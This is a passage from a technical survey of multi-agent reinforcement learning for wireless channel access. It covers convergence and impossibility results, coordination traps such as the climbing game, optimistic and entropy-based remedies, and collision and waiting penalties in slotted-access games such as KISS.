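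The networks already acted in a random order within each round, so strictly simultaneous switching was not the problem. But each network evaluated its action over a single round, and the others could all have changed theirs by the next one. In a follow-up, *Collaborative Spatial Reuse in Wireless Networks via Selfish Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wilhelmi, Cano and colleagues (2017) let only one network change its action in each round. That network then kept its action until its next turn and evaluated it by its average throughput over the rounds in between.

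In a four-network grid with three channels, throughput was much steadier when the networks learned in turn than when they all learned at once. Average throughput was slightly lower, because a network that has picked a poor action must keep it until its next turn. The results were similar in random layouts of two to eight networks for three of the four learning algorithms, including ε-greedy. The exception was Thompson sampling, in which a network draws a plausible value for each action from its past results and takes the action with the highest draw. It had been the steadiest algorithm in the grid, and taking turns did not help it in the random layouts. To take turns, the networks would also need to exchange messages or sense each other.

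### When two learners do settle

*Multi-agent Q-Learning of Channel Selection in Multi-user Cognitive Radio Systems* (Li, 2009) analyses two unlicensed radios that learn to share two channels when the licensed users are not using them. Each radio picks a channel with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where Q is its estimate of that channel's value and T is a temperature that sets how much it explores. At T = 0.1, a radio whose estimates differ by 0.5 picks the channel with the higher estimate about 148 times as often as the other.

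If both radios prefer channel 1, collisions lower both estimates for it until one radio changes its preference. Once they prefer different channels, their successes reinforce those preferences. Li uses learning rates that shrink like 1/t, so the noise averages out and the estimates follow a set of differential equations. Li argues that these equations always lead to a resting point.

The proof has a gap. It covers only rewards below 2T, and Li removes this limit by rescaling the rewards. But if T stays the same, smaller rewards make the radios explore more, so the rescaled system behaves differently. The limit matters a good deal. When every channel pays the same reward R, the difference d between a radio's two estimates at a symmetric split of the channels must satisfy

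$$d = R \tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{2T}\right),$$

which has a solution other than zero only if R is greater than 2T. For smaller rewards, the only resting point is the one where both radios choose at random and collide in half of the slots. With R = 1 and T = 0.1, there are also two resting points at which each radio uses its own channel more than 99.99% of the time.

Li's conclusion still holds for the averaged equations. The radios' choices depend only on two numbers, the difference in estimates for each radio, so the motion takes place in a plane. The equations shrink every area in this plane at a constant rate, but a cycle would trace a closed loop whose enclosed area stays the same, so the radios cannot cycle.

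This convergence needs shrinking learning rates, which suit a fixed environment. In practice, new radios appear and channels change, so a radio has to keep learning. When Li kept the learning rate at 0.4 or above and the exploration probability at 0.2 or above, the choices fluctuated substantially even in this small game.

### Steps that are too large

Palaiopanos and colleagues studied multiplicative weights with a constant step. This method is a standard no-regret method when the step shrinks over time. Each agent keeps a probability for every action. After each round, it multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller for actions with higher costs, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For an action with cost C and a step η, the factor is $(1-\eta)^C$ in the exponential version and $1-\eta C$ in the linear one.

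Suppose two agents choose between two channels, and each agent's loss is ½ if it has its channel to itself and 1 if they share one. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that under the exponential version with η = 1 − e⁻¹⁰, almost every start with identical probabilities leads to a cycle of length two. Solving their equations shows that both agents use channel 1 with probability 14.5% in one round and 85.5% in the next. They share a channel 75% of the time, compared with 50% if each chose either channel with equal probability. When one channel has higher losses than the other and the step is larger still, the behaviour can be chaotic, with cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points from which the agents never settle into a cycle.

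Both examples are fragile because they depend on the agents starting out identical. Under the exponential version, any difference between the two agents grows, and near the cycle it more than doubles each round. A difference of 0.1% in their odds of choosing channel 1 therefore separates them within about a dozen rounds. The cycle also occurs only with a step above about 0.9997. Real radios would rarely stay identical for long, but the examples show that agents with compatible goals can undo each other's gains by reacting too strongly.

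The linear version settles in every congestion game for any constant step size that keeps the factors positive. If the resting points are isolated and every action starts with nonzero probability, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. In the two-agent example with identical starts, the agents settle at the equilibrium where both choose at random, so they still share a channel half of the time.

### How exploration and sparse networks help

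In some other games, learning cycles or becomes chaotic without any such special start. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, examined whether more exploration can prevent this. They used a smooth, continuous-time model of Q-learning in which agents choose actions by the same formula as Li's radios. Each agent plays a two-player game with every neighbour and adds up the rewards. The joint policy settles at a single point, whatever the start, if every agent's temperature satisfies

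$$T > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\, d_{\max},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, and σ measures how far neighbours' interests coincide. If one neighbour's gain is always the other's loss, σ is zero and any amount of exploration is enough.

The threshold depends on how many neighbours each agent has, not on the size of the network. In simulations by Hussain and colleagues, the exploration needed for stability stayed the same as they added agents to a ring, where each has two neighbours, but grew in proportion to the number of agents when everyone interacted with everyone else. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to random networks. When each agent had few neighbours, learning settled with little exploration, even with 200 agents. An earlier study in which all agents affected each other had found failures with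 only five. This is encouraging for radio, where interference fades with distance.

The resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, where agents choose better actions more often but sometimes still choose worse ones. It is close to a Nash equilibrium when T is small. For agents with two actions, Hussain and colleagues' formula implies a Nash gap of at most 0.28T.

However, the exploration that guarantees convergence also prevents radios from settling on a lasting division of the channels. Suppose that each radio earns 1 for every neighbour on the other of two channels. Then σ is 2, and the condition requires T to exceed the largest number of neighbours that any radio has. Swapping the names of the two channels does not change the game, so it cannot change a unique resting point either. At that point, every radio must therefore use each channel half of the time.

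Less exploration makes such a division possible, but the guarantee no longer applies. Hussain and colleagues propose starting with high temperatures and repeatedly lowering the temperature of the agent with the largest bound on its Nash gap, until the policies no longer settle. The agents then keep the last stable joint policy. In 500 random games with 15 agents in a ring, this brought the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium. The method requires a central unit to set the temperatures.

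### What no learning rule can guarantee

All these results concern particular rules, but *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that no rule in a large class, called uncoupled rules, settles in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each agent's adjustment may depend on everyone's current policies and its own reward function, but not on others' reward functions. Independent learners have even less information. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time, and it holds even for games with only one equilibrium.

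One of their examples applies directly to radio. Three radios use two channels and interfere in a cycle, with radio 2 disturbing radio 1, radio 3 disturbing radio 2, and radio 1 disturbing radio 3. Each radio does best on a different channel from the radio that disturbs it, but with two channels at least one of the three always suffers interference. In the only equilibrium, every radio chooses between the channels at random with equal probability.

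Suppose an uncoupled rule always led to the equilibrium, and channel 1 became slightly more valuable to radio 3. At the new equilibrium, radio 1 uses channel 1 slightly more than half of the time, while the other two still use it exactly half of the time, and the rule must come to rest there. But radio 1's own rewards are the same in both games, so it must also stay still at this point in the original game. This means that when radio 1 alone moves away from one half, its rule does not pull it back, and the same is true of the other two. The growth rates of small deviations therefore add up to zero, so they cannot all be negative, as the theorem's kind of stable equilibrium requires.

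Failing to settle may even be an advantage here. If the radios start on channels 1, 2 and 1, and any radio that fails switches channels, exactly one radio fails in each slot, and the radios fail in turn around the circle. Each radio succeeds in two thirds of its slots, compared with half at the equilibrium.

Knowing the other agents' rewards does not remove the problem entirely. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) constructed a game with two players and three actions each whose equilibria form a closed loop. They proved that, for this game, no continuous, deterministic rule can have all equilibria as resting points and converge to them in a strong sense. This sense of convergence requires a quantity that falls whenever the players are away from equilibrium and is constant along the loop. The obstacle is topological, because a set that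 attracts the whole space of joint policies must, like that space, have no hole, and a loop has one.

The loop depends on a coincidence in the rewards that almost no game has. But near-equilibria can be unreachable even without that coincidence. In an earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that, with rewards between 0 and 1, there are games in which no such rule converges even to the set of joint policies with a Nash gap of up to about 0.09. This result still holds after small changes to the rewards, though it relies on treating every such near-equilibrium as a resting point.

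In games without such coincidences, a learning rule can converge to an exact equilibrium by picking one and moving straight towards it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) showed in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that computing even one step of this rule is as hard as finding an equilibrium, for which no efficient algorithm is known. They conjecture that if some rule with easily computed steps converges in all games, an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria must exist. The conjecture is still open.

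These theorems do not cover rules that make random moves. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that random experimentation and a memory of the last two periods are enough to reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, whenever the game has one. A radio that keeps its channel after a success and picks a new one at random after a collision needs even less memory, because a collision alone indicates that the channels are not yet properly divided.

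Uncoupled rules can also converge to correlated equilibria, where agents coordinate their actions as if they followed a shared signal, such as a timetable. They can reach Nash equilibria in restricted families of games, including some potential games, where one function tracks every agent's gains and losses. The three radios in the circle are not playing a potential game, because each radio disturbs one that does not disturb it in return.

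## Settling on an inferior arrangement

Learning radios can settle on a poor joint policy even when they all receive the same reward and so have no conflict of interest. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) tests a method with a common reward, in which each user learns to set its transmit power based on its own channel gain.

### Stuck on the slower channel

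*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example, restated here in radio terms. A transmitter and its receiver each pick one of two channels in every slot and cannot exchange messages about the choice. Two packets arrive if both pick channel a, one arrives if both pick channel b, and none arrive if they pick different channels. Each device's reward is the number of packets delivered.

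| Packets delivered | Receiver on a | Receiver on b |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter on a | 2 | 0 |
| Transmitter on b | 0 | 1 |

If the transmitter uses channel a with probability p and the receiver with probability q, the average reward is

$$J(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq.$$

Policy-gradient methods adjust an agent's probabilities directly, in small steps that follow the slope of the average reward. Here the slopes are

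$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 3q - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 3p - 1.$$

The transmitter gains from using channel a more often only if the receiver listens there more than a third of the time, and the same holds for the receiver. If p and q are both below 1/3, both slopes are negative, so both probabilities fall to zero and the devices settle on channel b, where they deliver 1 packet per slot. This is a Nash equilibrium, because if only one device moves to channel a, no packets get through.

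With plain gradient steps, the devices end up on channel b whenever p + q starts below 2/3, which is true of 22% of possible starting points. Devices that start by picking at random, with p = q = ½, end up on the better channel. Devices get stuck on b when they already use it most of the time, perhaps because channel a became available only recently.

Zhang and colleagues also built a version in which cooperation takes time. Each of two agents can stay where it is and earn 1 per slot, or go to a meeting point and earn nothing while it waits. If both are waiting at once, each usually moves to a state where it earns 10. The pair earns 6.18 per slot if both always set out for the meeting point, and 1.87 if both always choose to stay. But when both rarely set out, the slope again points towards staying, because an agent that goes alone gives up its reward for about ten slots and seldom meets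 the other.

A central learner that picks the channel for both devices avoids this trap. It chooses probabilities for the four joint actions, and the average reward is $2x_{aa} + x_{bb}$, where $x_{aa}$ is the probability that both use a and $x_{bb}$ the probability that both use b. Shifting probability to the joint action (a, a) always raises this sum. Starting from channel b, the central learner can move both devices to channel a in 1% of slots and earn an average of 1.01. If the two devices each try channel a independently in 1% of slots, both use it in about one slot in 10,000, and their average reward drops to 0.98. They would need a shared signal, such as a common random number, to make the same improvement.

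### A zero slope without an equilibrium

In another example from Zhang and colleagues, learning can settle at a point that is not even an equilibrium. In radio terms, a transmitter uses channel 1 with probability p and channel 2 otherwise, and a receiver tries to follow it. The transmitter cannot see the receiver's state, which changes as follows.

| Receiver's state | Transmitter uses channel 1 | Transmitter uses channel 2 |
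|---|---|---|
| Tuned to 1 | Stays tuned to 1 | Starts searching |
| Tuned to 2 | Starts searching | Stays tuned to 2 |
| Searching | Tunes to 1 | Tunes to 2 |

The reward is 1 in every slot that begins with the receiver tuned to either channel, and 0 in every slot that begins with a search. In the long run, the average is

$$J(p) = 1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{1 - p(1-p)}.$$

At p = ½, the receiver spends a third of its time searching, so J = 2/3. The slope of J is zero there, but changing p to ¼ raises J to 10/13, or about 0.77, and always staying on one channel raises it to 1.

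The slope vanishes at p = ½ because the receiver is equally likely to be tuned to channel 1, tuned to channel 2, or searching. Using channel 1 helps in the first case, does equal harm in the second, and makes no difference in the third. More accurate reward estimates would not help the transmitter, since it still could not tell which state the receiver is in. Remembering the last channel it used would help. After a slot on channel 1, the receiver is tuned to 1 with probability 2/3 and searching otherwise, so the slope is towards using channel 1 again.

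Learners are less likely to get stuck here than in the previous example, because the average reward is lowest at p = ½ and any random error in the estimated slope pushes the transmitter away from that point and towards a single channel. The zero slope is mainly a problem for the analyst, who cannot infer from it that no agent could do better. So for learning without further help, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the slope becomes small, up to errors that depend on how much each agent knows about its neighbours.

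### Five obstacles to coordination

*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) lists five problems that can keep independent learners with a common reward from coordinating.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Radio example |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium selection | Several joint policies are equally good, but mixing them is bad | Two radios could split two channels either way, and both pick channel 1 |
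| Shadowed equilibrium | Leaving the best joint policy alone is so costly that a safer action looks better | A fast mode works only if both access points use it, and causes heavy interference otherwise |
| Others' exploration | An agent reacts to a partner's experiment as if it were a new policy | A neighbour tries a channel once, and the radio that was using it leaves |
| Noise | The same joint action earns different rewards at different times | A signal fades |
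| Non-stationarity | An action's value changes as the others learn | A quiet channel fills up |

Exploration becomes a bigger problem as the number of agents grows. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With ten radios that each explore in 5% of slots, at least one explores in about 40% of slots.

The climbing game, a standard test case, has a shadowed equilibrium. Two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the number in the table.

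| Common reward | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a, a), but Matignon and colleagues calculate that agent 1 earns an average of −6.33 with a, −5.67 with b and 1.67 with c if its partner chooses at random. So c looks best to both agents early in learning, when they explore a lot. Once agent 2 mostly uses c, agent 1 does better with b, which earns 6 instead of 5. Agent 2 then also moves to b, which raises the reward to 7. They stop there because if either agent tries a alone, both receive −30.

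In this game (c, c) shadows (a, a), because an agent that switches away from (a, a) on its own may earn −30, while one that switches away from (c, c) on its own never earns less than 0. The term comes from Fulda and Ventura's *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, though Matignon and colleagues define it somewhat differently.

Agents that have found (a, a) can still move away from it. Suppose agent 1 has a learning rate of 0.3 and values a at 11 and c at 0. If agent 2 tries b once while agent 1 plays a, the reward of −30 lowers agent 1's estimate for a to 0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 30 = −1.3, and agent 1 switches to c.

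*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects this behaviour to risk dominance, a game theory criterion favouring the equilibrium that is safer when agents are unsure what the others will do. Independent learners that explore converge to the risk-dominant equilibrium under a wide range of conditions. With two agents, two actions and a common reward, the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant, which is consistent with the transmitter and receiver finding channel a from an even start. The better equilibrium and the risk-dominant one can differ only if there is a third action, as in the climbing game, or a third agent.

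*Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Channel Access in WLANs* (2024) reports an extreme case in which five Wi-Fi stations that always had data to send learned independently when to transmit. Throughput rose briefly while they explored, then their average reward fell to zero because all of them had learned to wait. If a delivered packet earns a reward, this outcome is not even an equilibrium, since any one station could have gained by transmitting while the others waited. The paper attributes the failure to non-stationarity. Each station probably learned a low value for transmitting while all five were colliding, and then rarely tried it again.

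### Optimistic learners

One remedy is for agents to assume that low rewards result from their partners' mistakes. *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2000) describes a method in which an agent raises its estimate for an action when the result is better than before, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates become 11, 7 and 5, so it chooses a. An agent also keeps its current action until it finds a better one, which prevents agents from combining actions from different, equally good equilibria. In cooperative games without randomness, this method provably finds an optimal joint policy.

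The agents still have to try the best joint action at least once. If the transmitter and receiver each try channel a in 5% of slots, they meet there after 400 slots on average. If five devices all had to choose the channel in the same slot, it would take 3.2 million slots on average.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, is a milder form of optimism. It uses a learning rate α for good surprises and a smaller rate β for bad ones:

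$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \begin{cases} \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0,\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0,\end{cases} \qquad \delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

In the two-channel example, with γ = 0 and small learning rates, the transmitter's estimate for channel a settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

$$\alpha\, q\,(2 - Q_a) = \beta\,(1-q)\,Q_a.$$

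Suppose the receiver listens on channel a in 10% of slots and α is ten times β. The transmitter's estimates then settle at about 1.05 for channel a and 0.99 for channel b, although the true averages are 0.2 and 0.9. The transmitter moves to channel a, the receiver has reason to follow, and they escape the inferior arrangement. For this to happen, the receiver must spend about 9% of slots on channel a, compared with 33% when α equals β. If the receiver tries channel a in only 5% of slots, α must be about 19 times β.

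*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats such optimism as a preference for risk. In its grid example, two agents receive the highest reward at one meeting point but receive a penalty of 10 if either strays from it. Agents that maximise their average reward often settle on a safer but inferior point, while agents that give more weight to good outcomes are more likely to find the better one.

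Radio researchers have used hysteretic learning to teach devices when to transmit. In *Towards Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Network Protocol Synthesis* (2021), each node learns without observing the others' actions, and its table does not grow with the number of nodes. *Medium Access using Distributed Reinforcement Learning for IoTs with Low-Complexity Wireless Transceivers* (2021) lets nodes use information from their immediate neighbours, with both throughput and fairness as goals.

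### How noisy channels mislead optimists

Optimism works if low rewards come from partners who can still change their behaviour. Suppose instead that both devices already use channel a, but fading is so severe that the channel delivers 2 packets in only 10% of slots and nothing in the rest. The transmitter gets the same pattern of rewards as it did when the receiver rarely listened there, so its hysteretic estimate is again 1.05. Both devices therefore stay on a channel that delivers an average of 0.2 packets per slot, when channel b would reliably deliver 1. A fully optimistic learner would make this mistake permanently after one successful slot. On a real radio link, a packet can be lost because of fading or another device's choice, and the sender often cannot tell which.

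To measure the effect of noise, Matignon and colleagues tested learning methods on the climbing game with fixed rewards, with a random reward of 14 or 0 for (b, b), and with random rewards for every joint action. The average reward for each joint action did not change between versions, so (a, a) was always best. The table shows how often the agents found the best joint action in 500 trials, with exploration tuned for each method.

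| Method | Fixed rewards | Random reward for (b, b) | Random rewards for every joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Optimistic (Lauer and Riedmiller) | 100% | 7% | Not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

A fully optimistic agent remembers the 14 it once earned with b and prefers b to a, which reliably earns 11. Recursive FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value) also tracks how often an action's best reward recurs, and uses that frequency to weight the best reward against the average. If both agents use b, the best reward is 14, the average is 7 and the frequency is one half, so b scores 10.5. If both use a, its score approaches 11. However, the method works only in games with a single state, so it cannot account for queues or changing channels.

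More agents make the noise harder to interpret. In a five-agent game with heavy penalties for failed coordination, adding noise cut hysteretic learning's success rate from 91% to 56% and plain Q-learning's from 100% to 10%. Recursive FMQ's success rate fell only from 97% to 94%.

The success of plain and hysteretic learners also depends on how quickly exploration decreases. In a two-agent game with similar penalties, plain Q-learning succeeded in 97% of trials when the exploration temperature was multiplied by 0.997 after every round. It succeeded in 73% of trials with a multiplier of 0.998 and in none with 0.9. An operator would have to find the right schedule for each network, probably without knowing the best joint policy.

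Lenient learners become less optimistic as they gain experience with an action, ignoring most low rewards at first and taking them more seriously later. Wei and Luke, in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, extended this idea to games with several states and random rewards.

### Removing the trap with randomness

Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy, which rewards the agents for keeping their choices random. They measure randomness by entropy. For a device that uses channel a with probability p, the entropy is

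$$h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero for a certain choice and largest at p = ½. In the two-channel example, the devices then maximise $J(p,q) + w\,[h(p) + h(q)]$, where the weight w sets how much randomness counts.

The original objective has two peaks, one for each shared channel, with a valley between them. When p and q change together, J curves upwards, with a curvature of 3. The entropy term curves downwards by at least 4w in every direction. Once w exceeds ¾, the sum is concave, so it has a single peak and the devices reach it from any start. At the peak, p = q and

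$$3p - 1 = w \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Solving this equation for several weights shows the price of the remedy.

| Entropy weight w | p = q at the best point | Packets per slot | Trap near channel b? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.33 | 0.998 | 1.99 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.59 | No |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.98 | No |

At w = 0.8, where the objective is concave, the devices lose about a fifth of the best throughput because each still spends 11% of its time on the slower channel. The objective doesn't have to be concave to remove the trap, which already disappears at a weight of about 0.32, where the loss is less than 1%. Above about 1.44, the devices deliver less than the 1 packet per slot they would get if they stayed trapped on channel b.

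The general theorem covers networks with many agents and states. It requires the entropy weight to exceed a bound on the curvature of J, divided by the smallest weight the entropy term gives to any local state. Learning then converges to the best joint policy for the new objective, apart from errors in sampling and in each agent's estimates from its neighbourhood. The proof also assumes that every action keeps some minimum probability throughout learning, and the guaranteed speed of convergence falls with the square of that minimum.

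The theorem's condition can be far too strict to be useful. For the two-channel example, the curvature bound in the proof requires an entropy weight above 160. At that weight, the devices would choose almost at random and deliver 0.75 packets per slot, fewer than in the trap. Zhang and colleagues describe strong entropy as a remedy but not a universal fix.

Randomness is especially harmful when radios need different channels. In the game where two radios succeed only if they choose different channels, any entropy weight above ½ leaves them choosing at random, as too much exploration did in Li's model. Without the entropy term, gradient learners don't get stuck in an inferior arrangement in this game, because any small disturbance moves them away from random choice and towards one of the two perfect arrangements.

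One compromise is to start with a large weight and gradually lower it. This works in the two-channel example because the devices are almost always on channel a by the time the trap reappears, and they stay there as the weight falls to zero. It fails in the climbing game because a large weight makes both agents choose almost at random, so c looks best, and lowering the weight then leads them to b and a reward of 7. The plain Q-learners in Matignon and colleagues' experiments also started by choosing almost at random and explored less over time, which probably explains why they found the reward of 11 in only 16% of trials.

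## Channel capture and selfish rewards

Unlike radios with a common reward, radios that earn individual rewards on a single channel have conflicting goals, because only one can succeed in any slot. Depending on how the designer sets the rewards, the radios may jam the channel, let one radio take it over, or share it about as well as slotted ALOHA allows.

### The access game

Suppose N radios share one slotted channel and always have a packet to send. In each slot, a radio earns 1 if it transmits alone, loses c if it collides, and earns 0 if it waits.

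With no collision penalty (c = 0), transmitting is never worse than waiting, since it gives a reward of 1 if all the others wait and 0 otherwise. If every radio therefore transmits in every slot, no packet gets through. Canzian, Xiao and colleagues (2012), in *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha*, show that a joint policy is an equilibrium exactly when at least one radio always transmits. The worst equilibrium delivers nothing, so the price of anarchy is infinite. Users in their model value throughput logarithmically, so an extra packet is worth less to a user who already gets many through, but each user still gains by transmitting more.

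Now let c be positive, and suppose the other N − 1 radios each transmit with probability p. They all wait with probability $(1-p)^{N-1}$, so transmitting pays on average

$$(1-p)^{N-1} - c\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^{N-1}\bigr].$$

A radio has reason to randomise only if this equals 0, the reward for waiting. In the symmetric equilibrium, therefore,

$$(1-p)^{N-1} = \frac{c}{1+c}, \qquad p = 1-\left(\frac{c}{1+c}\right)^{1/(N-1)},$$

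as Inaltekin, Chiang and colleagues (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Selfish Transmitters Sharing a Common Channel*, also found. For c = 1 and ten radios, p is about 0.074 and 37.1% of slots carry a packet, against 38.7% at the best common probability of 0.1. The table gives the share of successful slots for other cases.

| Radios | Best common probability, 1/N | Equilibrium, c = 0.1 | Equilibrium, c = 1 | Equilibrium, c = 10 |
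|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 16.5% | 50% | 16.5% |
| 10 | 38.7% | 21.3% | 37.1% | 9.6% |
| 40 | 37.3% | 21.7% | 35.2% | 8.9% |

A penalty of 1 gives nearly the best throughput at every network size, so no radio needs to know N. In a larger network each radio collides more often, so it transmits less. The ideal penalty is 1 for two radios and 0.63 for ten, and it approaches 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58, as the number of radios grows. *Stochastic Geometry based Medium Access Games in Mobile Ad hoc Networks* reports a similar numerical result, in which a penalty for retransmissions raised selfish radios' throughput to that of a cooperating team.

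To prevent deadlock, the penalty must apply to every transmission attempt. In *Stochastic Loss Aversion for Random Medium Access* (2012), users incur a penalty only for delivered packets, and the deadlock in which everyone always transmits remains stable because no packets are delivered and no one is penalized.

### Why equal shares are hard to keep

The game with a collision penalty has N more equilibria, each with one radio always transmitting while the rest wait, which is called channel capture. The radio that holds the channel earns 1 per slot, and any other radio would lose c by transmitting. Total throughput is at its maximum, but Jain's fairness index is only 1/N.

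Inaltekin and colleagues show that any group of two or more radios can also share the channel at random while the rest stay silent. With c = 1, two radios that each transmit half the time are enough to keep everyone else from transmitting, because a third radio would find the channel free in only a quarter of slots and lose an average of half a point per attempt. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (2012) likens the two-radio game to chicken, in which each player wants to hold firm while the other gives way.

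Suppose each radio changes its transmission probability in small steps that follow the slope of its average reward. For radio i, the slope is

$$(1+c)\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j) - c.$$

If all the radios transmit slightly too often, every slope is negative and they all back off. If only one transmits too often, the others collide more and back off, which leaves more of the channel free for that radio. The total load therefore corrects itself, but differences between radios grow. With ten radios, an excess common to all of them shrinks nine times as fast as a difference between them grows, so the channel can appear to work well for some time before one radio takes it over.

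Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues (2026) tested this game with c = 1 in *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?* They used bandit algorithms, which learn the value of each action without tracking a state, and ran each simulation five times for 30,000 slots. With one version of Thompson sampling, a single station ended up transmitting almost always, and throughput stayed near 1 at every network size. With another, a few stations took nearly all the successful slots, and throughput fell from about 0.92 with five stations to below 1/e in large networks.

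Two other algorithms, EXP3 and softmax, produced nearly equal transmission probabilities and throughput close to 1/e in large networks. Szczech and colleagues preferred softmax, which kept Jain's fairness index above 0.93. Measured over 450 slots, the index for 20 stations reached 0.9. Identical radios transmitting at random would take about as long to reach that level, so most of the remaining unevenness came from chance.

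But these equal shares may not last. Under the textbook softmax rule with Szczech and colleagues' settings, a small difference among ten radios takes about 34,000 slots to double, which is longer than the run. The radios may have stayed equal because they learned slowly. Radios using Thompson sampling settle on an action much sooner, which probably explains why capture appeared within the same time.

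### A cost for waiting

Channel capture depends on radios facing no penalty for staying silent, so *KISS*, by Wojnar and colleagues, penalises long waits. A radio with a packet to send can wait for about 25 slots without a penalty. After that, the penalty for each slot is 0.04 larger than for the one before, up to a maximum of 1 per slot. Any transmission resets the count, even one that collides.

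If one radio holds the channel, a radio that stays silent forever eventually loses 1 unit of reward in every slot. If it instead transmits once every 26 slots, it loses 1 in a certain collision and nothing while it waits, which averages about 0.04 per slot. The silent radios therefore get more reward by transmitting occasionally. When nine radios do this independently, the holder loses about 30% of its packets.

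It still earns an average of 0.4 per slot, so the reward does not discourage it from continuing. It would lose more than it gains only in networks of 19 or more radios. The waiting penalty rules out complete silence, but one radio could still dominate a small network. One of Wojnar and colleagues' experiments fits this calculation. When each radio saw only its latest observation instead of the last ten, networks of five and ten radios had higher throughput but much lower fairness. In networks of 15 or more, the shorter history made little difference to throughput, and fairness was close to ideal.

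Another way to discourage waiting is to penalise each radio for the age of the latest data it has delivered. *A Non-Cooperative Multiple Access Game for Timely Updates* (2020) analyses this version and shows that, if a collision lasts longer than a successful transmission, neither transmitting nor waiting is always at least as good as the other.

### The KISS experiments

In experiments by Wojnar and colleagues, each radio trains its own neural network while operating. The network's weights are partly random, which helps the radio randomise its actions. The researchers repeated every experiment with five random seeds and compared KISS with two older learning methods.

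ALOHA-Q divides time into frames with a fixed number of slots. Each radio keeps a Q-value for every slot and updates it after a success or failure, so that radios can settle into separate slots (*Evolution of MAC Protocols in the Machine Learning Decade*, 2023). DLMA is a deep Q-learning method from Yu, Wang and Liew's *Deep-Reinforcement Learning Multiple Access for Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (2017).

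| Method | Stations | Throughput | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KISS | All sizes tested | About 0.4 | High |
| ALOHA-Q, one slot per station | All sizes tested | 1 | Near 1 |
| ALOHA-Q, ten slots | 15 | 0.6 | Reduced |
| DLMA | 2 to 15 | High | Low |
| DLMA | 20 or more | Near 0 | – |
| KISS without the collision penalty | 25 or more | Near 0 | Below 0.2 |
| KISS without the waiting penalty | 35 | About 0.85 | Below 0.1 |

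The last two rows match the access game. Without a collision penalty, radios have no incentive to wait, so the channel jams. If waiting carries no penalty, a few radios take the channel and the rest stop trying to transmit. A Jain's index of 0.1 among 35 stations is equivalent to three or four of them sharing all the traffic equally.

With both penalties, each radio's transmission probability stayed close to 1/N. For 40 radios with c = 1, as in KISS, the access game alone gives a lower probability, 0.018 instead of 0.025. At that rate a radio would wait about 57 slots between attempts, long enough to incur the waiting penalty, which probably raised the transmission probability. The throughput of about 0.4 is slightly above the 0.381 that 15 identical radios without memory could achieve. KISS radios do have memory, and their shares may not have been exactly equal.

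ALOHA-Q does much better when the frame has exactly one slot per station, but setting the frame length this way requires knowing the number of stations. With ten slots and 15 stations, ten stations settled into slots while the other five kept searching and disrupted them. Light traffic is also a problem because a station learns about a slot only when it transmits there. At a total load of 0.3, even the ideal version of ALOHA-Q delivered only 0.25, while KISS delivered about 0.3. KISS also kept its throughput near 0.4 as stations joined and left, apart from brief drops.

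All these results come from a simulator in which every station hears every other, acknowledgements are immediate and a packet fails only if it collides. With hidden stations, a radio could hear an idle channel while its receiver was busy. Errors from fading would look like collisions. In the access game with a penalty of 1, even a radio that had the channel to itself would do better to wait if the error rate were above 50%. Szczech and colleagues did add random errors to their simpler model and found that throughput fell only in proportion to the error rate. Wojnar and colleagues present KISS as a way to discover access strategies, not as a protocol for real devices.

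### How a shared reward can also lead to capture

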